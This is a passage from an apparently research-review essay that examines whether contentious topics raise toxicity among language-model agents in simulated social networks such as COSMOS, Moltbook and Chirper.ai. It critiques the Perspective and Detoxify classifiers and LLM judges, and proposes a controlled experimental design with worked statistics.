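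The missing comparison is unfortunate because COSMOS is well suited to it. The program assigns topics without regard to persona, so a disagreeable agent is as likely to post about travel as about Islam. Apart from chance, a difference in toxicity between the two groups of topics could therefore not come from which agents wrote the posts. In the unmoderated runs, it could not come from a clash between agents either, because an agent writing a post sees nothing by other agents. It would have to come from the model's associations, the instructions or the classifier.

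The five unmoderated runs contain roughly 3,750 posts, about 1,875 per group. If around 35% of posts are toxic, the standard error of the difference between groups is about 1.6 percentage points, so a gap of 5 points would be easy to detect. Comments would add information about clashes and contagion, because they respond to what another agent has written on the subject.

Such a comparison would not rule out the instructions as a cause. The prompt for posts includes an instruction to decide whether to use toxic language based on the agent's personality and "the topic of the post". An agent that swears about abortion but not about cinema may be following that instruction. Agents produced almost no toxicity when the prompt didn't mention it, which suggests that the model's associations alone have little effect, although agents may have avoided contentious subjects in that test.

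The two lists differ in more than how contentious they are. "Islam", "immigrants" and "gay marriage" involve groups of people, who are ready targets for identity attacks, while food and fitness do not. "Government inefficiency" already contains a complaint. Sports and education, on the neutral list, can also cause bitter arguments. If the contentious list produced more toxicity, it would be unclear whether disagreement, the presence of a target or the negative wording was responsible.

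Fidone and colleagues print an exchange in which an agent assigned the topic of gender inequality posts a string of obscenities about women's rights and asks whether others agree. Another agent agrees completely and adds that men are stronger. The post is extremely toxic even though the two agents agree, so a contentious topic can evidently produce abuse by giving agents someone to attack.

### Removing politics from the Voat personas

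In one variant of the simulation of Voat's technology forum, Tomašević and colleagues removed the political leaning from every persona. This variant does not test the effect of topic, because the change was to the personas. Average toxicity was 17.3% lower than in the ordinary version, and the share of texts scoring above 0.5 was 23.8% lower. For comments, the average was only 2.6% lower. The confidence intervals for the two versions overlap on all these measures.

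This variant removes the agents' stated politics, but they can still share and comment on articles about political subjects such as censorship or diversity. The small effect therefore doesn't show that such subjects are harmless. The result is also imprecise, because the ordinary version of this small simulation produced only about eight texts a day for ten days. The 17% reduction could be due to chance.

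In the variant with fully neutral personas, average toxicity fell by nearly half, but the range of topics hardly changed. The number of topics fell by 2.5%, and nearly all of them still had a counterpart on Voat. So personas can make a large difference to toxicity even when agents discuss a similar range of subjects. The subject may still affect toxicity, since these measures would not detect a shift in how often agents discussed each one.

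The main simulation could have provided a more direct comparison. Tomašević and colleagues sorted its threads with a topic model, a program that groups texts by content. In one representative run, the model labelled 22 threads with words such as "white people" and "diversity", and grouped 21 others about gaming computers. They report toxicity and topics separately, so they don't show whether the first group was more toxic.

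Even that comparison would have two weaknesses. Agents in this simulation share articles that match their interests, so the two groups of posts may come from different agents. The toxicity classifier was trained on statements about minority groups, so it might rate a civil thread about diversity as more toxic than an equally civil one about graphics cards.

### Politics on Moltbook

Zerhoudi and colleagues report toxicity by topic, and their figures for Moltbook differ greatly between topics. The "toxic" column below excludes scams and manipulation, which have separate categories.

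| Topic | Share of all texts | Toxic | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 0.3% | 35.61% | 0.22% |
| Viewpoint (power, philosophy, aesthetics) | 21.4% | 5.41% | 10.00% |
| Identity (memory, consciousness, existence) | 22.5% | 3.01% | 16.79% |
| Spam | 1.6% | 1.47% | 65.01% |
| Technology | 20.7% | 0.50% | 66.93% |
| Socialising | 8.2% | 0.25% | 68.34% |
| Economics | 8.4% | 0.16% | 37.93% |
| Promotion | 16.9% | 0.04% | 37.67% |

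Political texts were about 70 times as likely to be toxic as texts about technology. The labelling method could have produced much of this difference, which at face value is the strongest evidence that contentious topics raise toxicity among agents.

Zerhoudi and colleagues labelled each text for topic and for toxicity by the same procedure, matching it to the nearest cluster of expert-labelled posts. If many of the posts that the experts had labelled toxic were angry posts about politicians, some "toxic" clusters would lie close to "politics" clusters, and a calm post about an election could receive both labels. The two labels are therefore not independent measurements, and the method itself may produce part of the link between them.

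One reason to suspect this is that only 0.22% of political texts, or about one in 450, were labelled safe. It is hard to believe that agents almost never mentioned a government or a policy neutrally, though they may well have been provocative about politics.

The rates in the table also don't match the overall toxicity rate. Weighted by topic size, they give 2.1%, while Zerhoudi and colleagues report 3.1% for the whole collection, probably because the breakdown by topic covers only some of the texts. The discrepancy can hardly reverse the ranking, but it is a reason not to treat 35.61% as exact.

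Differences between the agents that write about each topic could also explain part of the result. The table implies about 2,700 toxic political texts. Each of the ten accounts with the most harmful content produced at least 6,654 harmful items, so a single account with a political theme could have written most of the toxic political texts. Comparing texts from the same account would show whether an agent was ruder about politics than about software.

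The direction of the effect is also uncertain. Only 22.9% of the comments labelled political were replies to political posts. The rest brought politics into threads about something else, and Zerhoudi and colleagues describe many of these comments as off-topic attacks. An agent that is already trying to insult others may bring up politics because it provides good material, in which case the hostility leads to the topic.

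To test whether a topic provokes agents, it is better to sort comments by the subject of the post they answer, which is set before the agent writes anything, than by the subject of the comment, which the agent chooses as it writes.

Researchers can't avoid these problems by comparing Moltbook's communities, as Zhang and colleagues did with Reddit's, because 92.5% of the 863 communities with at least ten posts contained a mixture of nearly all topics. The "travel" community had no posts about travel, and the "chess" community covered many topics but not chess.

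Politics had a high rate of toxicity, but agents rarely discussed it, so by the figures in the table it accounts for only about 5% of toxic texts. "Viewpoint" accounts for more than half because it has 70 times as many texts as politics, though its rate is far lower. Even with full compliance, a ban on political discussion would have removed little of Moltbook's abuse.

### Humans as a contentious topic on Chirper.ai

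Lists of contentious topics usually come from human politics, but agents may have controversies of their own. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* identifies one on Chirper.ai, where "humans" was the seventh most popular of 89 topics in agents' posts. Some agents used the hashtag #KillAllHumans and others #SaveHumanity.

Hashemi and Macy had GPT-4o Mini classify each post about humans as positive, negative or neutral, then averaged the results for each agent. The averages formed two clear groups, one strongly for humans and one strongly against. Posts about humans expressed less joy and slightly more anger, disgust and fear than posts in general. They also expressed more optimism, and this difference was larger than for any of the negative emotions.

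The researchers name humans as one of the most toxic topics because it was a major theme when they ran a topic model on the toxic posts. A popular topic can be a major theme among toxic posts without having a high toxicity rate. By Bayes' rule,

P(toxic | humans) = P(humans | toxic) × P(toxic) / P(humans).

Suppose 10% of toxic posts are about humans. Posts about humans are then toxic at the average rate if they make up 10% of all posts, but at five times the average rate if they make up 2%.

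The Perspective classifier could give a high toxicity score to a post that condemns #KillAllHumans if the post includes the hashtag, because the hashtag contains the word "kill". Some of the apparent toxicity may therefore come from agents that were defending people.

It is unclear why so many agents took up the subject. Hashemi and Macy compared the topics of posts with the topics of agents' descriptions, and #KillAllHumans was among the topics least connected to the descriptions. The agents may have picked it up from each other, or their language model may have learned it from the many stories in which machines turn on their makers. But an agent's description helped predict which side it took. A model given only the description predicted the side with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that reaches 100 for perfect predictions) of 80. Adding information about the agent's network neighbours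 raised the score to 83. The descriptions may therefore have influenced agents' attitudes to humans more than their decision to discuss humans.

In the same study, Hashemi and Macy searched about 7 million posts for 253 political terms and had GPT-4o Mini classify the matches. Only about 66,000 posts, or 1%, had a liberal, conservative or moderate leaning, so politics was a minor subject on Chirper.ai as well. Conservative posts were the most toxic, with average toxicity scores 0.46 standard deviations higher than those of liberal posts and 0.80 higher than those of moderate ones.

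This suggests that both the political subject and the position an agent takes on it matter. Similarly, in the simulated Italian election, Composta and colleagues found more extreme toxicity when right-wing agents replied to their own side than when Five Star Movement supporters did. However, GPT-4o Mini labelled the political leaning of each Chirper.ai post from its text, and an insulting tone may have made it less likely to label a post moderate. The Chirper.ai study also compares political posts only with each other, so it doesn't show whether they were more toxic than posts about cats, another popular subject on the platform.

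### Everyday and political threads with aligned models

*AI-human hybrid conversations* (Chakraborty, You and Banerjee, 2026) gives some idea of how agents behave when there is little to argue about. The researchers had agents continue 120 Reddit threads about entertainment, gaming, relationships and technology for 15 comments each. The human comments predate ChatGPT, so they are unlikely to contain much machine-written text. The agents used GPT-5.2, a newer model than those in most simulations of toxicity.

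The human comments had an average toxicity score of 0.108 on Detoxify. The average was 0.028 for agents without a persona and 0.035 for agents with an age, a gender and a writing style based on real users. The personas made the agents' comments as short as human ones but only slightly more toxic. Agents in 485 threads from Moltbook were even less toxic. These averages combine the four subjects, none of which is contentious in the way that abortion is, so they provide a baseline but do not test the effect of topic.

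The agents stayed on the subject they were given. On a scale from 0 to 1, Chakraborty and colleagues found that the topics of the agents' comments differed by 0.04 from those of human comments in the same thread, and by 0.23 from those of human comments in other threads on the same broad subject. Researchers can therefore expect agents to discuss an assigned topic, at least for 15 comments.

Changing the mix of personas changed what the agents discussed within a subject. When women made up about 80% of the personas chosen to comment in the technology threads, the agents wrote more about usability, maintenance work and caring for others. The effects of personas and topics are therefore hard to separate when agents have some choice of what to write about. If a population with more angry partisans is more toxic, some of the increase may come from the subjects those partisans bring up.

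The human comments that agents read could also produce a topic effect. Agents without a persona scored 0.012 higher when they joined after 25 human comments than when they saw only the opening post. If human threads about immigration are more hostile than those about gaming, agents that continue them may become more hostile just by picking up the tone of the comments. A study that starts its simulations from real threads would need to match those threads for toxicity across topics before attributing a difference to the topic.

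Political topics alone have not made aligned agents hostile. Nudo and colleagues' agents replied to tweets about the 2024 US election and were rarely toxic when their prompts gave only a political leaning. In *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, every thread began with a post from r/politics. When the first reply was constructive, the other agents' average toxicity was about 0.001 on Detoxify, far below the 0.028 that Chakraborty and colleagues measured with the same classifier in everyday threads.

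The two figures show that differences in the model and the prompt can outweigh any effect of the topic, so comparing a political simulation from one study with a neutral one from another is of little use. The political threads used a different model, GPT-4o-mini, and the constructive reply may have set a polite tone, so the figures don't show that political topics make agents less toxic.

In the political threads, the tone of the first reply made a large difference even though the opening posts were the same. A contentious topic might still matter by making a hostile first reply more likely, but the experiment can't test this because the researchers wrote the hostility into the first agent's prompt.

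## How to measure toxicity and test for a topic effect

To test whether contentious topics make agents more toxic, researchers need a toxicity measure with similar error rates on texts about abortion and texts about food. The usual classifiers don't meet this standard, so a topic effect can appear or disappear depending on how researchers score and count the texts.

### How the classifiers work and where they fail

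Detoxify is a neural network trained on labelled comments that Jigsaw released for three public competitions, so its definition of toxicity is largely the same as Perspective's. A language-model judge is an ordinary language model instructed to label or rate a text.

*Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025), a study of ways to make models less toxic, scored the same model-written texts with Detoxify and Perspective and found a correlation of 0.91. Classifiers with similar training data tend to make the same mistakes, so this correlation doesn't show that either one is right. A high correlation also doesn't make their thresholds interchangeable. If Detoxify gave every text half of Perspective's score, the correlation would be perfect, but a threshold of 0.6 would flag no texts with Detoxify.

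Hartmann and colleagues, who reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective, trace some of its errors to the way Jigsaw built it. Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is both rude and likely to drive people away, but the people who labelled the training comments could call a comment toxic for either reason. Perspective also scores each text without the surrounding thread and uses only the first 501 characters. A 100-word comment in COSMOS can be longer than that, so an insult in its last few words might not affect the score.

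Some kinds of text are especially likely to cause errors:

- **Identity words.** In Jigsaw's own early tests, "I am a gay man" scored as toxic.
- **Quotation.** "He called refugees vermin and nobody objected" condemns an insult but also contains it. Perspective has a record of treating replies that oppose hate speech as hateful.
- **Swearing.** Detoxify's documentation warns that it scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent, so "damn good soup" could get a high score.
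- **Sarcasm and polite contempt.** "I'm sure that took all the thought you're capable of" contains no rude word. Perspective systematically misses hate speech that depends on background knowledge, and it probably misses much of this too.

These errors are unlikely to cancel out when researchers compare topics. Identity words can exaggerate a topic effect, and polite contempt could hide one, particularly among aligned models, which rarely use rude words.

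Perspective performs poorly on political text in general. Hartmann and colleagues cite a comparison of Perspective with human judgements of incivility in congressional tweets, in which its F1 score was at most 0.33 at any threshold. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged texts that really are uncivil) with recall (the share of uncivil texts that the classifier flags), and a perfect classifier scores 1. The score is low partly because incivility isn't quite the same as toxicity. But many researchers who study political agents are interested in incivility and use Perspective.

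### Text that language models write

Perspective and Detoxify were trained on human comments, and agents may write differently. In *HateBench*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) had six models write about 34 identity groups, sometimes with the models' safety training bypassed. They labelled 7,838 of the texts by hand as hateful or not and compared these labels with those of several classifiers. The table gives the classifiers' F1 scores on these texts and, for comparison, on human-written comments.

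| Classifier | All six models | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Human comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Detoxify, original version | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Detoxify, version trained to reduce bias | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

The classifiers were more accurate on text from most of the models than on text written by people. GPT-4 was the exception, apparently because it swore so much. Profanity appeared in 53% of its harmless texts, compared with 17% of GPT-3.5's. Perspective correctly labelled 82% of GPT-3.5's harmless texts as non-toxic, but only 46% of GPT-4's. An agent whose persona makes it swear cheerfully about football could therefore score as high for toxicity as one that insults people.

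Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, repeated the study and got a similar F1 score for Perspective. They also tested newer models, including GPT-5-nano and the open model GPT-OSS. Neither wrote anything hateful, even with the prompts meant to bypass safety training, so the study can't show how much hate speech from such models the classifiers would miss.

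Shen and colleagues replaced one word at a time with a placeholder and found that "gay" influenced Perspective's scores more than any other word. Becker and colleagues found that Perspective correctly flagged 87 texts about gay people as hateful and wrongly flagged 508, including one that called gay people awesome. However, these counts add up to more than the 486 texts that the study generated for each identity group, so they probably include human comments. The original study's results also didn't show these false flags, and Becker and colleagues suspect that their own choice of thresholds caused them.

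One study used GPT-5-mini to label texts for hate speech because there were too many to label by hand. Its labels matched human labels on 87.6% of a sample of 900 texts. It wrongly labelled 58 harmless texts as hateful and 19 hateful texts as harmless, so it would overestimate the rate of hate speech. Its accuracy also depended on which model had written the text. Its labels differed from human labels on 36% of texts from OPT, an older open model, and on none from GPT-5-nano. When a study compares agents built on different models, a difference in the judge's accuracy could therefore look like a difference in behaviour.

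When GPT-5-mini labelled the new texts, OpenAI's moderation classifier performed best on every measure. Becker and colleagues think this is likely because both come from OpenAI. Researchers can reduce this problem by choosing a judge from a different developer than the agents' model and checking its labels against human ones.

A judge has two advantages over Perspective. It can take the whole thread as input, which should help with quotation and sarcasm, and it can rate severity. *How Growing Toxicity Manifests* (2025), a study of posts on X about US immigration, used a judge so that it could rate the severity of posts from 1 to 5, and the ratings correlated reasonably well with human ones. Such a scale could distinguish a topic that provokes a lot of mild rudeness from one that provokes a small amount of serious abuse.

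### Replication after Perspective closes

Perspective is still running in early December 2026 but will close at the end of the month. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access after February and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. The closure will affect COSMOS more than most simulations, because Perspective's scores determine which agents receive a message or a ban during the run. Another team could still rerun the unmoderated forum, but it would have to replace the moderator to repeat the moderated runs.

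Exact replication was already difficult because, according to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw retrained the model without letting users choose or record a version. One team rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a standard collection of prompts, with a later version. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. Two simulations scored a few years apart could therefore have quite different toxicity rates even if the agents had written identical texts.

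Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 existing datasets. Researchers can score the same texts with a replacement for Perspective and find the threshold that best reproduces Perspective's labels. For new work, Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or open classifiers with fixed versions. Anyone who uses a language-model judge should publish its prompt and settings. Teams that already have access to Perspective could also score their simulated texts before the end of the month and publish the texts with their scores.

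### Thresholds and the share of agents ever toxic

The threshold matters more for some classifiers than for others. Becker and colleagues found that Detoxify's F1 score hardly changed over a wide range of thresholds, while Perspective's fell quickly on either side of its best threshold. The threshold can also affect a comparison between topics. If gun control makes agents curt but not abusive, the toxicity rate for gun control may be higher than for food at a threshold of 0.5 but the same at 0.8. Reporting the rates at several thresholds would show this.

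Coppolillo and colleagues set their toxicity threshold for Chirper.ai at the 90th percentile, which fixes the overall toxicity rate at 10%. Such a threshold would also distort a comparison between topics. In a study with equal numbers of contentious and neutral texts, the two toxicity rates would have to average 10%, so if one were 14%, the other would be 6%. The comparison would still show which group was more toxic, but setting the percentile separately for each topic would make both rates 10% and erase the topic effect.

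The share of agents who were ever toxic has a different problem, because it rises as agents comment more, even if each comment is no more likely to be toxic. If every comment has a 2% chance of being toxic, about 64% of agents (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) would be expected to have been toxic at least once after 50 comments each.

This helps to explain why two studies of Chirper.ai report such different shares of toxic agents.

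| | *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* | Coppolillo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agents ever toxic | 31% | 61% |
| Agents in the data | About 32,000 | About 75,000 |
| Texts that count | Posts | Comments on posts |
| Classifier | Perspective | Detoxify |
| Threshold | 0.5 | Top 10% of scores |

The 61% probably also leaves out agents that never commented, since the calculation uses the posts that each agent answered.

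The two shares are a poor guide to the toxicity rate, as some rough arithmetic shows. The 32,000 agents in the first study wrote 7 million posts, or about 219 each. If every agent had posted equally often and had the same chance of being toxic in each post, a toxicity rate of only 0.17% would have made 31% of agents toxic at least once. In the second study, if every comment had a 10% chance of being in the top tenth, nine comments per agent would have been enough to reach 61%. Neither calculation estimates the true rate, because real agents differ widely in how often they post and how toxic they are. But the 61% figure clearly doesn't mean that agents in the second study were twice as toxic as those in the first.

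To make the shares comparable, both teams could use one classifier and one threshold, and count the same number of texts from every agent. If an agent has written *n* texts, of which *t* are toxic, the chance that a random sample of *k* contains at least one toxic text is

1 − C(n − t, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* texts from *n*. An agent with four toxic texts out of 200 would count as toxic in the full data, but it has only a 35% chance of counting as toxic in a sample of 20. Averaging these chances over all agents with at least 20 texts gives a share that no longer grows with activity.

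The cut-off for calling an agent toxic can affect other findings too. With a cut-off of four toxic posts, assortativity is 0.100 on Chirper.ai and 0.200 on one of the human networks, which suggests that toxic agents cluster less than toxic people. Using different cut-offs for the two networks can suggest the opposite, because assortativity on Chirper.ai rises to 0.134 with a cut-off of eight, while the human network's is 0.125 with a cut-off of one.

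### Why one long run isn't enough

Texts from one run share personas, a feed and a history, so they provide less information than the same number of independent texts. If *m* is the number of texts in a run and ρ is the correlation between two texts from the same run, the variance of the run's toxicity rate is larger than it would be for independent texts by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Suppose a run has 1,500 texts, as in COSMOS, and ρ is only 0.01. The factor is then about 16, so the run gives about as much information as 94 independent texts. Adding more texts to the same run hardly helps, because the factor grows almost as fast as the number of texts. Running the simulation again with a new random seed helps much more.

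In their simulation of Voat, Tomašević and colleagues calculated one average for each of 30 runs and based their confidence intervals on the differences between those averages, so having many texts in each run did not make the result look more certain than it was.

Repeating runs doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from using a limited set of personas or topics. If all the runs use the same 30 personas, the result may hold only for those personas. Suppose a study has ten contentious and ten neutral topics, and the topics' true toxicity rates have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points within each group. The standard error of the difference between the groups is then at least √(4²/10 + 4²/10), or about 1.8 points, however many runs there are. A study that compares only abortion with food can show that those two topics differ, but not that contentious topics in general are more toxic.

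### Starting level, drift and contagion

A thread about abortion could be more toxic than one about food because agents are ruder from the start, because they become ruder over time, or because they react more to each other's rudeness. Testing each explanation requires a different comparison.

| Explanation | Comparison that tests it |
|---|---|
| Higher starting level | The same personas' first texts on each topic, before they have read anything by other agents |
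| Drift | Early and late texts of the same kind, by the same agents, on the same topic |
| Contagion | Matched runs in which agents with the same instructions read different texts |

A higher starting level, drift and contagion can occur in any combination. If comments about abortion were toxic 8% of the time throughout a thread, and comments about food 3% of the time, abortion would have a higher starting level but no drift. Contagion can occur without lasting drift, as in the simulated Reddit threads where a hostile first reply set off a quarrel that soon faded. Drift can also occur without contagion, for example if an agent keeps rereading its own rude posts.

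Drift is easy to confuse with a change in who is writing. In the Voat simulation, agents joined and left every day, so late texts came mostly from different agents than early ones. A test for drift should therefore compare early and late texts from the same agents. It should also compare posts and comments separately, which the shuffling test showed to be necessary.

### A design that could isolate the topic effect

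A good experiment would have every persona discuss every topic, so that angry agents couldn't gather in the contentious threads. The topics should also vary in whether they involve an identity group, because classifiers make more mistakes about such groups. For example:

| | Involves an identity group | Doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Contentious | Immigration | Gun control |
| Neutral | Islamic architecture | Hiking |

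If immigration and Islamic architecture both had high toxicity scores while gun control and hiking had low ones, identity words would be a more likely explanation than contention. Five topics of each of these four kinds would give ten contentious and ten neutral topics. People should rate beforehand how contentious each topic is, so that the lists don't depend on the researchers' guesses.

The experiment could use three models, including an uncensored one and a recent aligned one. It would also need two kinds of prompt, one that never mentions toxicity and one that permits it. Neither should tell agents to match their tone to the topic or the thread. Otherwise, a topic effect might only show that agents follow instructions. The prompt that Fidone and colleagues chose for COSMOS included such an instruction.

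Each kind of prompt should come in several wordings. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Ju, Williams and colleagues, 2024) compared simulations of changing opinions with standard mathematical models and found that even small changes in wording or whitespace could alter the results. The study didn't measure toxicity, but there is little reason to expect toxicity to be more stable. Giving each group of personas a different wording would account for this sensitivity without extra runs.

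Every run would then have a matched partner:

1. The researchers write one civil opening post for each topic. A group of 30 personas comments on it, with two comments from each agent.
2. In the isolated run, each agent's prompt contains only the opening post.
3. In the interactive run, the prompt also contains the latest comments by other agents. The personas, speaking order and random seeds are the same as in the isolated run.
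4. Each run covers one topic, so a quarrel about abortion can't spill over into a thread about food.

The first comment should be identical in both runs of a pair, because the prompt and seed are the same. If it isn't, something other than interaction differs between the runs. The interactive prompts are longer, and the length alone could affect the model. A few extra runs with prewritten civil comments in place of the agents' comments would test for this, though civil comments might also calm the agents.

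One run for each combination of twenty topics, three models, two kinds of prompt and two reading conditions comes to 240 runs per group of personas. Five groups would need 1,200 runs and produce 72,000 comments, about as many texts as 48 runs of COSMOS.

### Calculating the effects

For a given model and kind of prompt, let R(k, i) be the toxicity rate for topics of kind *k* under reading condition *i*. The topic effect is the difference between the rates for contentious and neutral topics:

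T(i) = R(contentious, i) − R(neutral, i).

The interaction effect is the change in that difference when agents can read one another:

I = T(interactive) − T(isolated).

Here is an invented example for one model:

| Prompt | Reading condition | Neutral topics | Contentious topics | Topic effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permits toxicity | Isolated | 4% | 9% | 5 points |
| Permits toxicity | Interactive | 6% | 17% | 11 points |
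| Doesn't mention it | Isolated | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.2 points |
| Doesn't mention it | Interactive | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.3 points |

When the prompt permits toxicity, the topic effect is 5 points for isolated agents, so contentious topics start higher. The interaction effect is 11 − 5 = 6 points. Reading other agents also raises toxicity by 2 points on neutral topics, so contagion isn't limited to contentious ones. Without permission, the topic and interaction effects nearly disappear, so in this example the topic matters mainly when the prompt allows toxicity.

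A positive interaction effect can occur even when agents don't react more strongly to each other on contentious topics. If interaction doubled every rate, from 4% to 8% on neutral topics and from 9% to 18% on contentious ones, the topic effect would grow from 5 to 10 points, but contentious topics would still be 2.25 times as toxic as neutral ones. Reporting the ratio alongside the difference makes this visible. In the table, the ratio rises from 2.25 to 2.83, so interaction increases toxicity by a larger factor on contentious topics than on neutral ones.

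The margin of error should be based on the variation between groups of personas, not between the 72,000 comments. If the five groups have interaction effects of 9, 2, 7, 4 and 8 points, the average is 6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.4 to 9.6. With ten groups and the same spread, the interval would run from 3.9 to 8.1. These intervals apply to the twenty topics in the study, and the uncertainty about other topics would be larger.

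Further runs could show why interaction matters by using groups whose members all hold the same view. If the effect disappeared, disagreement would be the likely cause. If it persisted, agents might be copying each other's tone or joining in abuse of outsiders.

### Checking the result with human ratings

Human raters should label a sample from every topic without knowing which model, prompt or reading condition produced each text. They will still know the topic, and Hartmann and colleagues note that raters' beliefs affect what they call toxic in borderline cases, so each text needs several raters with different politics.

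The ratings make it possible to correct the classifier's errors. Rearranging the earlier formula for the measured rate gives the true rate,

R = (M − f) / (s − f),

where *M* is the measured rate, *s* is the share of toxic texts that the classifier catches and *f* is the share of harmless texts that it wrongly flags. Researchers need to estimate *s* and *f* separately for each topic, because a difference in false alarms can look like a topic effect.

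It is better to sample flagged and unflagged texts separately, because a simple random sample may contain few toxic texts. At a toxicity rate of 2%, a sample of 500 would include only about ten. Suppose the classifier flags 10% of texts, and raters find that 60% of the flagged sample and 1% of the unflagged sample are toxic. The estimated toxicity rate is then 0.10 × 60% + 0.90 × 1% = 6.9%. The unflagged sample has to be fairly large. If the 1% comes from three toxic texts in 300, the true share could plausibly be between 0.2% and 2.9%, which alone gives the overall estimate a range of more than two percentage points.

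Aligned models may write so little toxic text that even this design finds no difference between topics. If 3,000 texts contain no toxic ones, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.1% (roughly 3 divided by the number of texts, assuming they are independent). For these models, having raters score hostility from 1 to 5 would be more informative. The scores could show a shift from friendly to cold or condescending replies, which a toxicity rate would not capture.
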